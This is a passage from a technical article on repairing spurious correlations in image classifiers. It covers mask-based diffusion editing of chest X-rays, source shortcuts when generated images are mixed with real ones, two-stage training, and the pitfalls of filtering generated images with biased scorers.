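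Learned correlations may not be the only reason the X-rays lost drains and side markers. Those X-rays came from collections that were not in the diffusion model's training data, and Pérez-García and colleagues suggest that editing such images also makes them look more like the training images. A similar problem could affect anyone who uses a general photo editor on specialised pictures.

### Why automatic masks can fail too

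A mask limits which pixels an editor may change, but an automatically created mask can include the correlated feature too. DiffEdit, for example, creates a mask by comparing the diffusion model's predictions for two prompts, such as "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", and marking the areas where they differ. If the model has learned to associate collapsed lungs with drains, its predictions can differ around the drain as well.

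Pérez-García and colleagues compared DiffEdit's masks with outlines of the pneumothorax drawn by people. The overlap score was only 18.4 out of 100. It rose to only 33.8 when they chose the best settings for each image, which requires already having the correct outline. The masks often missed parts of the pneumothorax and included the drain.

Even a correct mask can cause problems if the editor can't change anything outside it. When the researchers used DiffEdit to add a dense white patch to a lung, it left a dark gap between the patch and the heart, where a real patch would have blurred the border. A classifier could learn to use seams like this as a new cue.

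*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) describes FastDiME, which uses another kind of automatic mask. A classifier that recognises the unwanted feature, such as a pacemaker, steers the editor, so the method needs no prompt. At each step, FastDiME estimates the finished picture and compares it with the original. The areas that differ most form the mask, and the method restores everything outside it to the original. This keeps the changes small but doesn't guarantee that they are in the right place. The method's design suggests that if the classifier recognises chest drains partly by the collapsed lung beside them, it may push the editor to change the lung too.

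### RadEdit's two masks

RadEdit uses one mask for the area that should change and another for the area that must stay the same. For the drain example, the edit mask covers the pneumothorax and the keep mask covers the drain. The rest of the X-ray belongs to neither, so it can adjust slightly to fit the edit. The method works as follows:

1. Add noise to the original X-ray and store a noisy version of it for every step of the diffusion process.
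2. Start from the noisiest version and predict the noise with and without the prompt, as in classifier-free guidance.
3. Inside the edit mask, use the guided prediction. Everywhere else, use the prediction made without the prompt.
4. Remove some of the noise. Inside the keep mask, put back the stored version of the original for that step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains.

Written as formulas, with each mask equal to 1 inside its area and 0 outside:

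noise prediction = edit mask × guided prediction + (1 − edit mask) × prediction without prompt

next image = keep mask × stored original + (1 − keep mask) × edited image

The guidance in step 3 is very strong, with a weight of 15 (w = 14 in the formula given earlier). Such strong guidance could cause large unwanted changes if used on a whole image, but here it acts only where the pneumothorax is. The method also reuses noise taken from the original X-ray at each step, which helps preserve its structure. With a different way of recovering that noise, the overlap score for the lungs fell from 93.9 to 86.2.

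RadEdit assumes that correlated features mostly occupy different parts of the image. If a drain crosses the collapsed area, a strip of the pneumothorax may remain, because the keep mask is applied last and overrides the edit there. Many correlated features have no clear outline. A lake reflects light onto a duck's feathers, so a mask around the duck would keep the reflected light too. One hospital's scanner may affect the contrast of an entire X-ray, and no mask could separate that contrast from the lungs.

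Pérez-García and colleagues edited X-rays to make about 630 that showed a drain without a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), whereas the real test set had only 16. A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX was right about 93.3% of the real test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones, evidently because it took the drain as a sign of pneumothorax. To check that the edits didn't simply confuse every classifier, the researchers tested a second one, also trained to trace the outlines of collapsed lungs and drains. It scored 93.7% on the real images and 81.7% on the edited ones.

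The researchers repeated the test with COVID-19. The positive and negative X-rays came from different hospital collections, so a classifier could tell them apart by markers and framing. It correctly classified 99.1% of the real test images, but only 5.5% of the images edited to remove the signs of COVID-19 while keeping the hospital's visual traits. A classifier trained on positive and negative images from the same source did about equally well on the real and edited images.

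### What carries over from tests to training

The two masks should also help with training images, but the labels need more care. ALIA changes the correlated feature and keeps the class, so a waterbird in a new forest is still a waterbird. In the drain example, RadEdit keeps the drain and changes the class. The new label, "no pneumothorax", comes from the instruction, so it is wrong if part of the collapse remains in the image. The second classifier still classified 18.3% of the edited images as showing a pneumothorax. Some of these may be failed edits, and others may be mistakes by the classifier, which the researchers believe still relied on drains to some extent.

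Often only one of the two correlated attributes is practical to edit. To create images of blond men for CelebA, an editor could turn blond women into men, which changes most of the face, or recolour dark-haired men's hair, which changes an area that is easy to mask. Recolouring the hair is probably easier, but hair colour is the class, so the image will be mislabelled if the edit fails.

Masks also take time to make. Pérez-García and colleagues used datasets in which people had already outlined the collapsed lungs and drains. For everyday photographs, a segmentation model can outline a bird automatically, and Yazdan Parast and colleagues inpaint only part of each image before pruning the results. For rare medical findings, someone may have to draw every outline by hand, which takes much more work for a training set of thousands of images than for a test set of a few hundred.

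RadEdit also scores every edit automatically. It uses a model trained on X-rays and radiology reports to compare two changes:

edit score = cosine similarity between the change in the image's embedding and the change in the text's embedding

The researchers discard edits that score below 0.2. They warn that the model behind the score may itself be biased, and that the score cannot detect the unwanted changes LANCE and DiffEdit make. If that model also associates drains with collapsed lungs, an edit that removes both could score well.

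### Retraining on edited X-rays

*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, September 2026) gives some evidence that an editor trained on biased images can still help repair that bias, despite what the drain example might suggest. The researchers selected chest X-rays for training so that pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, was linked with sex. At a bias level of 95%, for example, 95% of the men had no effusion and 95% of the women had one.

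They trained image generators on this biased set and used them to make one new X-ray for every original, with the proportions reversed. The combined set was balanced as long as the new images showed what they were meant to. They then trained a classifier on all the images and tested it on X-rays without the artificial bias.

The generators receive values for age, sex, effusion and lung volume instead of a written prompt. When one value changes, the researchers have three ways of treating the others:

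- **Deterministic** editing leaves all the other values as they were.
- **Undirected** editing adjusts them according to the statistical links in the data.
- **Causal** editing adjusts only those that the changed value is assumed to affect. Age can affect effusion, for example, but effusion cannot affect age.

The next table shows the classifier's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with an effusion above a random one without. Guessing gives 50%. The first figure in each cell is for training data with complete labels, and the second is the average over five versions of the data in which 1% to 100% of the images had labels.

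| Bias level (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Real images only | Deterministic edits | Undirected edits | Causal edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link with sex) | 91.4 / 85.3 | 91.2 / 86.7 | 91.9 / 88.1 | 91.6 / 87.6 |
| 80% | 86.4 / 81.1 | 88.0 / 81.7 | 87.2 / 83.6 | 87.6 / 84.2 |
| 90% | 85.1 / 78.5 | 84.3 / 79.1 | 86.7 / 81.5 | 85.0 / 81.5 |
| 95% | 81.8 / 76.4 | 82.6 / 77.1 | 84.0 / 79.0 | 84.3 / 79.2 |

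On average, every type of edit helped at every bias level shown. Some edits did not help in individual settings, such as deterministic and causal edits at a bias level of 90% with complete labels. Across all 21 settings, including the most extreme bias, average AUC rose from 78.9% to between 79.8% and 81.7%.

A weaker correlation does not explain all of the improvement, because the average also rose at a bias level of 50%, where there was no correlation with sex. New images can help simply by adding training data, especially when few of the originals have labels. With complete labels, the gain from undirected edits grew with the bias, from 0.5 points at 50% to 2.2 points at 95%, as one would expect if the edits were also reducing the bias.

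With complete labels, raising the bias level from 50% to 95% lowered AUC by 9.6 points. Causal edits at the 95% level recovered only 2.5 of those points, although the combined set should have been balanced.

At a bias level of 100%, editing barely helped, raising AUC from 50.3% with real images alone to 52.7% with causal edits. Every woman in that training set had an effusion and no man did, so the generator had little basis for separating sex from effusion. ALIA's training set was also completely biased, but its editor had learned from a huge collection of other pictures, which presumably included some ducks on land. A text-guided editor can therefore help where a generator trained only on the biased data cannot, although the drain example shows that outside training data can contain the same correlation.

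Ibrahim and colleagues also measured how much the edits changed patients' apparent age. Adding or removing an effusion changed it by an average of 3.5 years with deterministic edits, 3.8 years with causal edits and 9.7 years with undirected edits. People with effusions are older on average in this collection, so undirected edits made patients look older when adding an effusion and younger when removing one. This strengthened the link between effusion and age, though the edits were meant to break the link between effusion and sex.

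Retraining with the edited images narrowed the gap in AUC between the best and worst age groups on X-rays from another hospital collection. The gap was 8.7 points without new images, 7.7 with undirected edits, 6.7 with causal edits and 6.2 with deterministic edits.

Causal editing depends on correct assumptions about what affects what. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers deliberately reversed the assumed causes, and causal editing lost its advantage. A prompt such as "make this patient healthy" doesn't state any of these assumptions, so the editing tool may change the patient's age along with the lungs.

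Editing also gave less variety than generating new images when few originals had labels. With 1% of labels and no link with sex, causal edits gave an AUC of 83.7%, compared with 87.2% for new images from the same type of generator. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of labelled X-rays available for editing. That shortage should be less of a problem when the common group is large, as in the toy dataset.

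### How often editors change something else

More recent medical image editors can follow instructions while leaving most of the image unchanged. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) compared their own editor with RadEdit and two newer language-guided editors, InstructX2X and PRISM, on 2,400 requests to add or remove one of six findings, including pneumothorax.

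Their editor runs two versions of the diffusion process side by side, one with the instruction and one without. A learned map sets how much of each version to use at each step and in each part of the image. At the end, the editor copies the original pixels back into the areas the map marks as unchanged. The researchers trained the editor on pairs of X-rays taken of the same patient at different times, and left out pairs with documented changes in unrelated findings or devices. This should make the editor less likely to learn that drains disappear along with collapsed lungs.

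| Editor (Afaq and Raza) | Made the requested change (%) | Also changed something else (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RadEdit | 92.0 | 7.0 |
| InstructX2X | 92.8 | 8.0 |
| PRISM | 93.2 | 9.0 |
| Afaq and Raza's editor | 97.4 | 0.8 |

Much of the advantage comes from copying the original pixels back. Without that step, the rate of unintended changes was 4.1%. A version that kept the step but did not use the learned map during diffusion had a rate of 1.4%.

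Afaq and Raza ran all the comparisons themselves, on images from the same hospital collection they had used to train their editor, which may have favoured it. Two readers who did not know which editor had made each image also judged 240 of the requests. After the readers settled their disagreements, the rate of unintended changes was 1.7% for Afaq and Raza's editor and 7.1% for RadEdit, which was close to the automatic evaluation's result. Nobody retrained a classifier on these edits, so their effect on a learned correlation is still unknown.

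A low overall rate of unintended changes could also hide a high rate for one combination, such as drains and collapsed lungs. Afaq and Raza's results rule out the worst case for their editor, which preserved medical devices in 476 of the 480 X-rays that had them. Of the 182 requests to remove a pneumothorax, 170 passed every check, so at most 12 (6.6%) could have involved an unintended change. RadEdit's published figures do not allow a similar calculation.

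If the overall rates did apply to drains, editing would still break most of the correlation. In the earlier example with 800 edited X-rays, the share of images without a pneumothorax that show a drain would rise from 1% to 45% if every drain survived editing. If the editor lost 7% of the drains, the share would rise to 42%.

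## Generated origin as a new shortcut

Even if every added image shows exactly what its label states, the enlarged training set can teach a classifier the wrong rule, because the added images came from a generator and the original ones from a camera. If the generator supplied only the rare combinations of bird and background, a classifier that can tell generated images from real ones can work out the class from the background and the image's origin, without using the bird. A rule that relies on this distinction is a source shortcut.

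### A rule that is right 97.4% of the time

Filling the gaps in the toy dataset takes 900 generated waterbirds on land and 900 generated landbirds on water. All four groups then have 950 images:

| | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| On water | 950 waterbirds, 50 landbirds | 900 landbirds |
| On land | 50 waterbirds, 950 landbirds | 900 waterbirds |

Neither the background nor the origin of an image now predicts its class on its own, since waterbirds make up half of the images with water and half of each source. Together they almost determine the class, because a classifier can follow the usual background rule for real images and reverse it for generated ones. This correctly classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 real images and all 1,800 generated ones, or 3,700 of 3,800 (97.4%).

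The 100 images it gets wrong are the real minority images. In use, the classifier receives only real photographs. On these, the rule makes the same predictions as the old background rule, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

Before the images were added, the background rule was right 95% of the time. The attempted repair created a more accurate shortcut. Both rules have 100 exceptions, but these make up 2.6% of the enlarged training set, compared with 5% of the original. Getting them right therefore improves the standard training objective less than it did before.

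The rule works only as well as the classifier can recognise an image's origin. If it does so correctly for a share d of the images in every group, then

accuracy of the rule = (3,700 × d + 100 × (1 − d)) / 3,800

This gives 96.4% at d = 99%, 87.9% at d = 90%, and 50% when the classifier can only guess.

A network may be able to use generated origin as a shortcut by learning a single visual pattern. If the generator draws water with unusually smooth ripples, for example, the network can learn to recognize generated lakes, which always appear with landbirds. Otherwise, it would have to combine two cues that are useless separately, the background and whether the image was generated, which is harder than learning that water means waterbird.

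### Why adding images cannot remove the link

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, proved that no choice of added images avoids this problem entirely. Let Y be the class, B the background and G the origin, real or generated. Their Theorem 1 assumes that one background is more common than another in one class and less common than it in another class. Then every dataset that someone can make by adding generated images satisfies

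P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

This means that the background and the origin, taken together, always carry some information about the class.

In the toy dataset, 95% of the real images with water show waterbirds, as do 5% of the real images with land. Adding generated images cannot change these shares, because only real images count toward them. If background and origin together carried no information about the type of bird, both shares would equal the share of waterbirds in the whole dataset. Because the two shares differ, background and origin together still help predict the type of bird.

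Qraitem and colleagues reach the contradiction by comparing counts within each class. The ratio of water to land backgrounds is 950 to 50 among real waterbirds and 50 to 950 among real landbirds, but independence would require equal ratios. The argument also covers cases outside the theorem's assumption. If 95% of waterbirds and 60% of landbirds were on water, the ratios would be 19 and 1.5, and adding images could not make them equal.

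The theorem is about counts, so it would hold even if the generated images were indistinguishable from photographs, or were replaced by a second batch of real photographs. But a classifier can exploit an image's origin only if it can detect that origin. Qraitem and colleagues therefore assume that real and generated images differ, and cite earlier work in which diffusion models left recognisable traces.

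The theorem also proves only that the shortcut is available. A network that recognises the birds would be right on 100% of the toy training set, compared with 97.4% for the shortcut. Which rule the network learns depends on how easy each one is to learn, which the theorem does not cover.

It also doesn't set a minimum for how much the two cues reveal, which depends on where the generated images go. The next table gives the best accuracy a classifier could reach on the toy training set without using the bird.

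| Training set | Background alone | Background and origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 real images | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The same, plus 1,800 generated images in the rare groups | 50.0% | 97.4% |
| The same, plus 450 generated images in every group | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| The same, plus 900 generated images in every group | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| Only 50 real images per group, plus 900 generated images in every group | 50.0% | 50.0% |

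Spreading the generated images evenly makes origin much less useful, but it leaves part of the old correlation with the background. A classifier that recognised the birds in generated images and used the background in real ones would still be right 97.4% of the time. The theorem does not apply to the last row because that approach removes real images (1,800 of the 2,000 photographs).

### Mixing the two sources or keeping them apart

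Qraitem and colleagues tested the effect on three datasets. In CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, the classifier had to recognise smiles, and gender was the correlated feature. In UTKFace, it had to recognise gender, and age was the correlated feature. In SpuCo Animals, it had to distinguish small dogs, big dogs, landbirds and waterbirds, and the correlated feature was the background (indoors or outdoors for dogs, land or water for birds). The researchers removed images that didn't follow the correlation until between 90% and 99.9% of the remaining images did (95% to 99.9% for SpuCo Animals).

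They made the new images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the prompt "A photo of {bias} {class}", and compared three ways of using the same number of them:

- **Uniform balancing** fills up the rare groups until all groups are the same size.
- **An added balanced set** spreads the new images evenly over all groups.
- **From Fake to Real (FFR)** trains the network on a balanced generated set first, and then on the real images alone. Neither stage contains both sources, so origin cannot help to predict the class.

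The table gives accuracy on SpuCo Animals in per cent, averaged over the bias rates, for a ResNet-50 with standard training.

| Method (Qraitem and colleagues) | Real images: worst group | Real images: average over groups | Generated images: worst group | Generated images: average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6 | 68.1 | – | – |
| Uniform balancing | 59.5 | 75.6 | 68.7 | 82.5 |
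| Added balanced set | 48.9 | 76.8 | 80.7 | 91.1 |
| FFR | 72.6 | 83.4 | 89.2 | 96.3 |

FFR did best, but mixing the sources through uniform balancing still nearly doubled worst-group accuracy, from 30.6% to 59.5%. A network that relied entirely on background and origin would have gained nothing on real images, so this one must have learned a good deal about the animals.

The row for the added balanced set shows the clearest sign of a source shortcut. The network scored 80.7% on the worst generated group but only 48.9% on the worst real one. A network that recognised the animals in generated images but relied on the background in real ones would produce such a gap. Part of the gap must have another cause, because FFR also did 16.6 points worse on real images, even though its last stage used only real images.

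Other results fit the explanation less well. Of the methods, uniform balancing makes origin the most informative, so a strong source shortcut should have hurt it most, yet it beat the added balanced set by 10.6 points on real images. This is probably because an added balanced set puts half its images into groups that were already common, which leaves more of the original correlation in place. Both results varied considerably (±8.2 and ±5.8 points), but they suggest that the remaining background correlation did at least as much harm as origin.

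A source shortcut would also make the worst group differ between real and generated images. After uniform balancing in the toy dataset, it would cause errors on real waterbirds on land and on generated waterbirds on water, because the only generated lakes in training had landbirds on them. Qraitem and colleagues report the lowest accuracy for each source but not the group it belongs to, so their table does not test this prediction.

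They also plotted the networks' internal representations of images. Real and generated images formed separate clusters after either kind of mixing, but were closer together with FFR. In examples showing which image regions influenced a prediction, networks trained on mixtures responded to generator errors, such as a dog's foot with three toes. The clusters show that a network can distinguish real from generated images, which a source shortcut requires, but they do not prove that its predictions depend on this distinction.

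### How much of the benefit comes from separation

Reversing the two stages helps to separate these explanations. A network that trains on real images first and generated images second still never sees both sources together. On SpuCo Animals, its worst-group accuracy was 59.6%, almost exactly the same as with uniform balancing. Qraitem and colleagues think that the network adapts too closely to the generated images in the last stage. Keeping the sources apart was therefore not enough to produce FFR's advantage, because the network also had to finish on real images.

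Another experiment varied the generated images used in the first stage. On CelebA-HQ, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without generated images, 69.6% when the generated set had the same bias as the real one, and 82.3% when it was balanced. Pretraining on images that did not weaken the correlation therefore accounted for 10.7 points of the 23.4-point gain, and balancing them added the other 12.7. When the prompts did not specify gender, FFR reached 77.6%.

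Qraitem and colleagues also degraded the generated UTKFace images with blur, pixelation and noise. This should make the images easier to recognise as generated, so it should reduce accuracy more for the mixtures than for FFR. Worst-group accuracy fell by 7.0 points with uniform balancing, 7.3 with an added balanced set and 5.6 with FFR. These differences are in the expected direction but small compared with the variation between results. The test would also be uninformative if the networks could already identify almost every generated image before it was degraded.

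The harm from mixing also varies widely between datasets. Besides the balanced mixtures described earlier, Basu and colleagues tried adding a group-balanced generated set to all the real images. Worst-group accuracy was lower than with their two-stage training by 36 points on CelebA and 10 on Waterbirds, but by only about one point on UTKFace. The drops differed this much even though origin and the correlated feature together carried information about the class in all three datasets, as the theorem requires.

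*Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (Liang, Tureci and colleagues, 2026) provides an even better comparison because it held the number of images constant and changed only how they were made. The study used NICO, a photo collection with 60 kinds of object in six contexts, and added 229,000 generated images to balance the groups.

| Images added to NICO (Liang and colleagues) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
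|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 85.3 |
| From plain prompts naming the object and context | 33.5 | 85.2 |
| From the same prompts, steered by a standard classifier's uncertainty | 49.2 | 85.3 |
| From a generator fitted to each training image | 49.2 | 85.8 |

Plain prompts did not help, even though the counts were balanced. A source shortcut would produce this result. But the other two methods had the same counts and gained 14 points, so a mixture can work even when origin and context predict the class. Liang and colleagues suggest that generated images work better when they resemble the original dataset. Resemblance could help by reducing source shortcuts or by teaching the network more about the objects in the test photographs. It cannot be the only factor, because the classifier-steered images did equally well without being fitted to individual photographs.

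A source shortcut may also be one reason why the edited images in the chest X-ray study by Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas recovered so little of the performance lost to bias, although the study did not test for this. The generated images had the reverse of the bias in the real ones, so at a bias level of 95%, sex and origin together would have predicted the diagnosis for about 95% of the combined set.

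### How easily a classifier can recognise the source

Detectors of generated images give some idea of how visible the images' origin is. *HiMix* (2026) trains such a detector partly on blends of real and generated pictures and tests it on GenImage, an older benchmark. Even a much weaker variant detected 85.7% of the generated images at a threshold meant to mistake 1% of the real ones for generated. At those rates, the background-and-origin rule would be right on about 90% of the toy training set.

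Detection rates on an older benchmark are weak evidence about the newest generators, whose images may have fewer visible errors. But learning a source shortcut is much easier than general detection, which has to work on images from generators the detector has never seen. A classifier only has to separate one generator's images from one collection of photographs, and it can use any consistent difference between them, including differences unrelated to flaws in the generator.

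For example, the photographs might show small, distant birds under a grey sky, while the generator puts every bird in the centre of the picture in soft light. The photographs might also have compression marks that the generated files lack. Liang and colleagues note that plain prompts often produce viewpoints and backgrounds unlike those in the original dataset. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the "real" images have a pasted look that a good generator would not reproduce, so a more realistic generator could even make the two sources easier to tell apart.

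Measuring recognisability in the dataset itself is therefore more useful. A small network could be trained to separate real from generated waterbirds on land, and its accuracy on new images used as d in the formula above. A source shortcut would be unlikely if the network did no better than chance, but available if it were nearly perfect. In that case, the final classifier's accuracy could be compared on real and generated images of each group. Both measurements would be rough because the toy dataset has only 50 real waterbirds on land.

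### Training in two stages

FFR's main attraction is that it works with any generator and does not require anyone to identify the differences between the sources. Its weakness is that the real images used in the second stage still have their original bias, so the network can relearn the background rule from them. Basu and colleagues try to prevent this by freezing everything except the last layer. Qraitem and colleagues combine the second stage with methods such as group DRO, which raised FFR's worst-group accuracy, averaged over their three datasets, by about three points from 70.3%.

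FFR also needs careful tuning. For each dataset and bias rate, Qraitem and colleagues chose a learning rate and decided whether to freeze the network's normalisation layers. They kept at least ten validation images for every group. With only ten, a single image changes the group's measured accuracy by ten percentage points, and setting aside even that many may be difficult for a very rare group.

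When Basu and colleagues reran FFR, its two-stage training did not always improve worst-group accuracy over a classifier that used no generated images. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 69.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 68.9% on CelebA, but fell from 74.3% to 67.4% on UTKFace. When 99.9% of images followed the correlation, accuracy rose on Waterbirds and UTKFace but fell from 31.7% to 22.8% on CelebA.

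*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from training on generated and real chest CT images in separate stages. The classifier had to recognise COVID-19 in patients of different ages and sexes, and was scored by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. Training on a mix of 500 real images and 40,000 balanced generated ones gave a coefficient of 0.157 in the worst subgroup. Pretraining on the same 40,000 generated images and then training on 585 real ones gave 0.524.

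The researchers credit the training schedule, but the result is not clear evidence about source shortcuts. The mixture contained 80 generated images for every real one, so the real images had little influence. When the researchers mixed the 40,000 generated images with 40,000 real ones, the worst-subgroup coefficient was 0.31, compared with 0.17 for all the real training images alone. The generator had also trained on the partition used as the test set in these experiments. Both schedules used its images, so this does not obviously favour either one, but it makes their absolute results less reliable.

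The reverse order, with real images first and generated ones second, can work if the second stage changes the network selectively. *AIM-Fair* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a classifier trained on biased real images and adjusts it on balanced generated ones. To choose which parameters to adjust, it compares how each would change in training on the real images, on generated images with a similar bias, and on balanced generated images. A difference between the first two shows that a parameter is sensitive to whether images are real or generated, while a difference between the last two shows that it is sensitive to the bias. The method updates only parameters that rank low in sensitivity to origin and high in sensitivity to bias.

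The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In the CelebA columns, the classifier had to recognise smiles, and the correlated feature was gender or age. In the UTKFace column, it had to recognise gender, and the correlated feature was ethnicity.

| Method (Zhao, Liu and colleagues) | CelebA, gender | CelebA, age | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 71.5 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
| Balanced generated images only | 78.5 | 82.4 | 82.7 |
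| Balanced generated set added to the real images | 73.7 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| Generated images used to balance the groups | 75.1 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Real images first, then generated, all parameters updated | 82.7 | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| Real images first, then generated, selected parameters updated | 84.2 | 87.8 | 84.3 |

In both mixtures, adding real images to the generated ones lowered worst-group accuracy. A source shortcut could explain this. For the added balanced set, the correlation that remains in the pooled data may also have contributed. Updating selected parameters was just 1.3 to 1.8 points better than updating all of them. The method updated only parameters that met two criteria, and at the best setting about 88% met each one. Most of the gain came from using the generated images in a separate stage. Zhao, Liu and colleagues did not compare their training order with FFR's, so it is unclear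 why finishing on generated images worked well here and poorly on SpuCo Animals.

### Treating origin as a group, or generating for every group

Group DRO can also counter a source shortcut if its groups are defined by origin as well as class and background. Real waterbirds on land are then grouped separately from generated ones, so high accuracy on the generated images cannot mask failures on the real ones. Across the three datasets of Qraitem and colleagues, training methods that accounted for origin in this way raised worst-group accuracy for the added balanced set from 52.6% to 69.0%, still slightly below the 70.3% that FFR reached with standard training.

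The drawback is that the shortage of real examples returns. In the toy dataset, the group of real waterbirds on land still has 50 images, and the method must give them as much weight as hundreds of others. Qraitem and colleagues also point out that recording origin doubles the number of background categories, which makes training harder. Part of the improvement is probably unrelated to origin, because group DRO also reduces the classifier's reliance on the background.

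Generating images for every group removes the need for group labels during training, but it takes many images to dilute the correlation in the real ones. In the toy dataset, lowering the background rule's accuracy to 55% would take 16,000 generated images, 4,000 per group. Real photographs would then make up only 11% of the training set, so the classifier would learn what birds look like mostly from generated images.

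### Giving real images the same marks

Another approach is to pass the real images through the same generator, so that every training image carries the generator's traces. A photograph can go through Stable Diffusion's compression and decoder without changing its content. A light Img2Img pass would reproduce more of the generator's texture. If the synthetic images are edited photographs, one could also edit photographs from the common groups, moving waterbirds from one lake to another as well as from lakes to forests.

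This would remove the difference only if both kinds of image received the same traces. A decoder can add its characteristic texture to a photograph, but it will not give a photographed duck the malformed feet of a generated one. Stronger processing would produce such errors, but could also blur the details that identify the class or change the bird entirely. The classifier would also be trained on processed images but used on unprocessed ones, unless its owner processed those too. None of the experiments on source shortcuts above tested this remedy. (Geng and colleagues' study of how generator artefacts affect training on retrieved photographs belongs with the other retraining results.)

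### Penalising the use of edited pixels

Editing offers a further option, because a comparison with the original photograph shows which pixels changed. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use this information during training. They subtract the original image from the edited one and mark the pixels with large differences. They then measure how strongly a small change in each marked pixel would affect the classifier's score for the correct class, and add a penalty:

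total loss = classification loss + α × (sum of squared effects of the edited pixels)

The setting α controls the penalty's strength. If an edit has moved a waterbird into a forest, the trees are the edited part, so the penalty pushes the classifier to recognise the waterbird by the bird itself. The penalty would also discourage the classifier from relying on any traces the generator left among the trees.

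Nagano and colleagues tested this with edits from ALIA. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 71.4% with ALIA alone to an average of 80.7% with the penalty. The gains were much smaller on images of 200 bird species (71.7% to 72.0%) and on wildlife camera images (83.5% to 84.4%). None of these figures are worst-group accuracies. The Waterbirds gain cannot be attributed to removing a source shortcut, because a penalty on the background directly targets the original correlation. They did not test a dataset in which only the rare groups contained edited images.

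The method cannot help with images generated entirely from text, since every pixel in them is new. Even in edited images, the bird may carry traces of the generator if the whole picture passed through the generator's decoder, and such small differences fall below the threshold. The penalty also needs a comparison image, so it does not apply to the original photographs, where the classifier can still use the background.

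Nagano and colleagues acknowledge that many of the masks include leftover background or artefacts, but accuracy fell by less than one point when they enlarged or shrank the protected area by up to 30%. In an experiment on locating birds in mixed photographs, the penalty raised memory use during training from 10 to 14 gigabytes and the time for one pass through the data from 140 to 150 seconds. The network needed fewer passes, however, so total training time fell from 1.9 hours to 0.6.

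## Filtering and checking the added images

Some of the new images will not match their text, whichever tool supplies them. Most projects therefore filter the images before training, usually with another model, because using text was meant to avoid checking thousands of images by hand. But a filtering model that has learned the spurious correlation can discard the images that would weaken that correlation in the training data.

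### A filter that undoes the correction

The simplest filter drops every image whose CLIP score, a measure of its similarity to its prompt, falls below a threshold. The right threshold is hard to choose. In *SD-MAR* (2026), a threshold of 15 removed 6 of 2,074 pairs of generated images in one set and none in two other sets of 2,990 and 937 pairs. The lowest score in the set of 2,990 was 16.27. Passing such a lenient threshold is poor evidence that every pair was good.

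A stricter threshold removes more images, but it may remove correct images more often than incorrect ones. Suppose someone requests 1,000 images of waterbirds on land and gets 600 on land and 400 on water. If the scorer gives higher scores to images with water, the filter might keep 50% of the land images and 90% of the water images. That leaves 300 images on land and 360 on water, so the correct share falls from 60% to about 45%.

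In the toy dataset, the training set would be better without the filter. Adding all 1,000 new images would lower the share of waterbirds on water from 95% to 68%, while adding only the 660 that passed the filter would lower it to 79%.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the number of correct images divided by the number of wrong ones:

odds after filtering = odds before × (share of correct images kept / share of wrong images kept)

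Here the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.83. A filter, however strict, improves the set only if it keeps a larger share of the correct images than of the wrong ones.

The rates in this example are invented, but the background does affect how CLIP scores a bird. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits CLIP's image embeddings into 50 concepts and removes those that describe the background. This raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy at naming the birds in Waterbirds by 22.6%. The bias should be strongest when the filter compares an image only with the class name. Basu and colleagues' combined score should partly offset the bias towards water, because the real images of waterbirds on land show forests as well as birds.

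A classifier trained on the original data can be an even worse filter. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, describe a common approach that discards generated images if a classifier misclassifies them. A classifier that looks only at the background would misclassify all 600 waterbirds on land and discard them, then keep the 400 on water. (ALIA's filter, which discards confident predictions, has a related weakness.)

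Filters also tend to favour typical images. Liu and colleagues found that generators already produce too many typical examples of a class, and in their experiments, choosing images by CLIP score worked so poorly that they left it out of the main graph. Their own method calls a real image "homogeneous" if it is the nearest neighbour of another image in its class, and "heterogeneous" otherwise. It chooses generated images to match both kinds, using

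score = α × diversity + (1 − α) × fidelity

Fidelity is how similar a generated image is to a real one, and diversity is how far it departs from the typical pattern. The method needed up to 40% fewer generated images than other selection methods to match the accuracy of training on real data. But it isn't designed to break spurious correlations. For example, two similar photographs of ducks in a forest could be each other's nearest neighbours, so both would count as homogeneous even though ducks in forests are rare.

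### Asking about the bird and the background separately

Checking the bird and the background separately prevents a strong match on the bird from making up for a wrong background, because an image has to pass both checks. Suppose a vision-language model first checks whether the bird is on land, and passes 90% of the images where it is and 10% of those where it isn't. The images that pass then go to the same biased scorer as before, which is now used only to check whether the bird is a waterbird.

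| Filter (1,000 images, invented rates) | On land | On water | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| One score that favours water | 300 | 360 | 45% |
| Background question only | 540 | 40 | 93% |
| Background question, then biased class check | 270 | 36 | 88% |

The biased class check still lowers the correct share, but the background question has already removed most of the images it would have favoured. The filtering also discards more than half of the good images. Greying out the background before the class check should help, because it would remove the water that biases the scorer. If the scorer then kept good and bad images at the same rate, the correct share would stay at 93%.

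Background questions should also be worded without negation. To catch images of ducks on forest ponds, the checker should also ask whether there is any water in the picture and require the answer "no".

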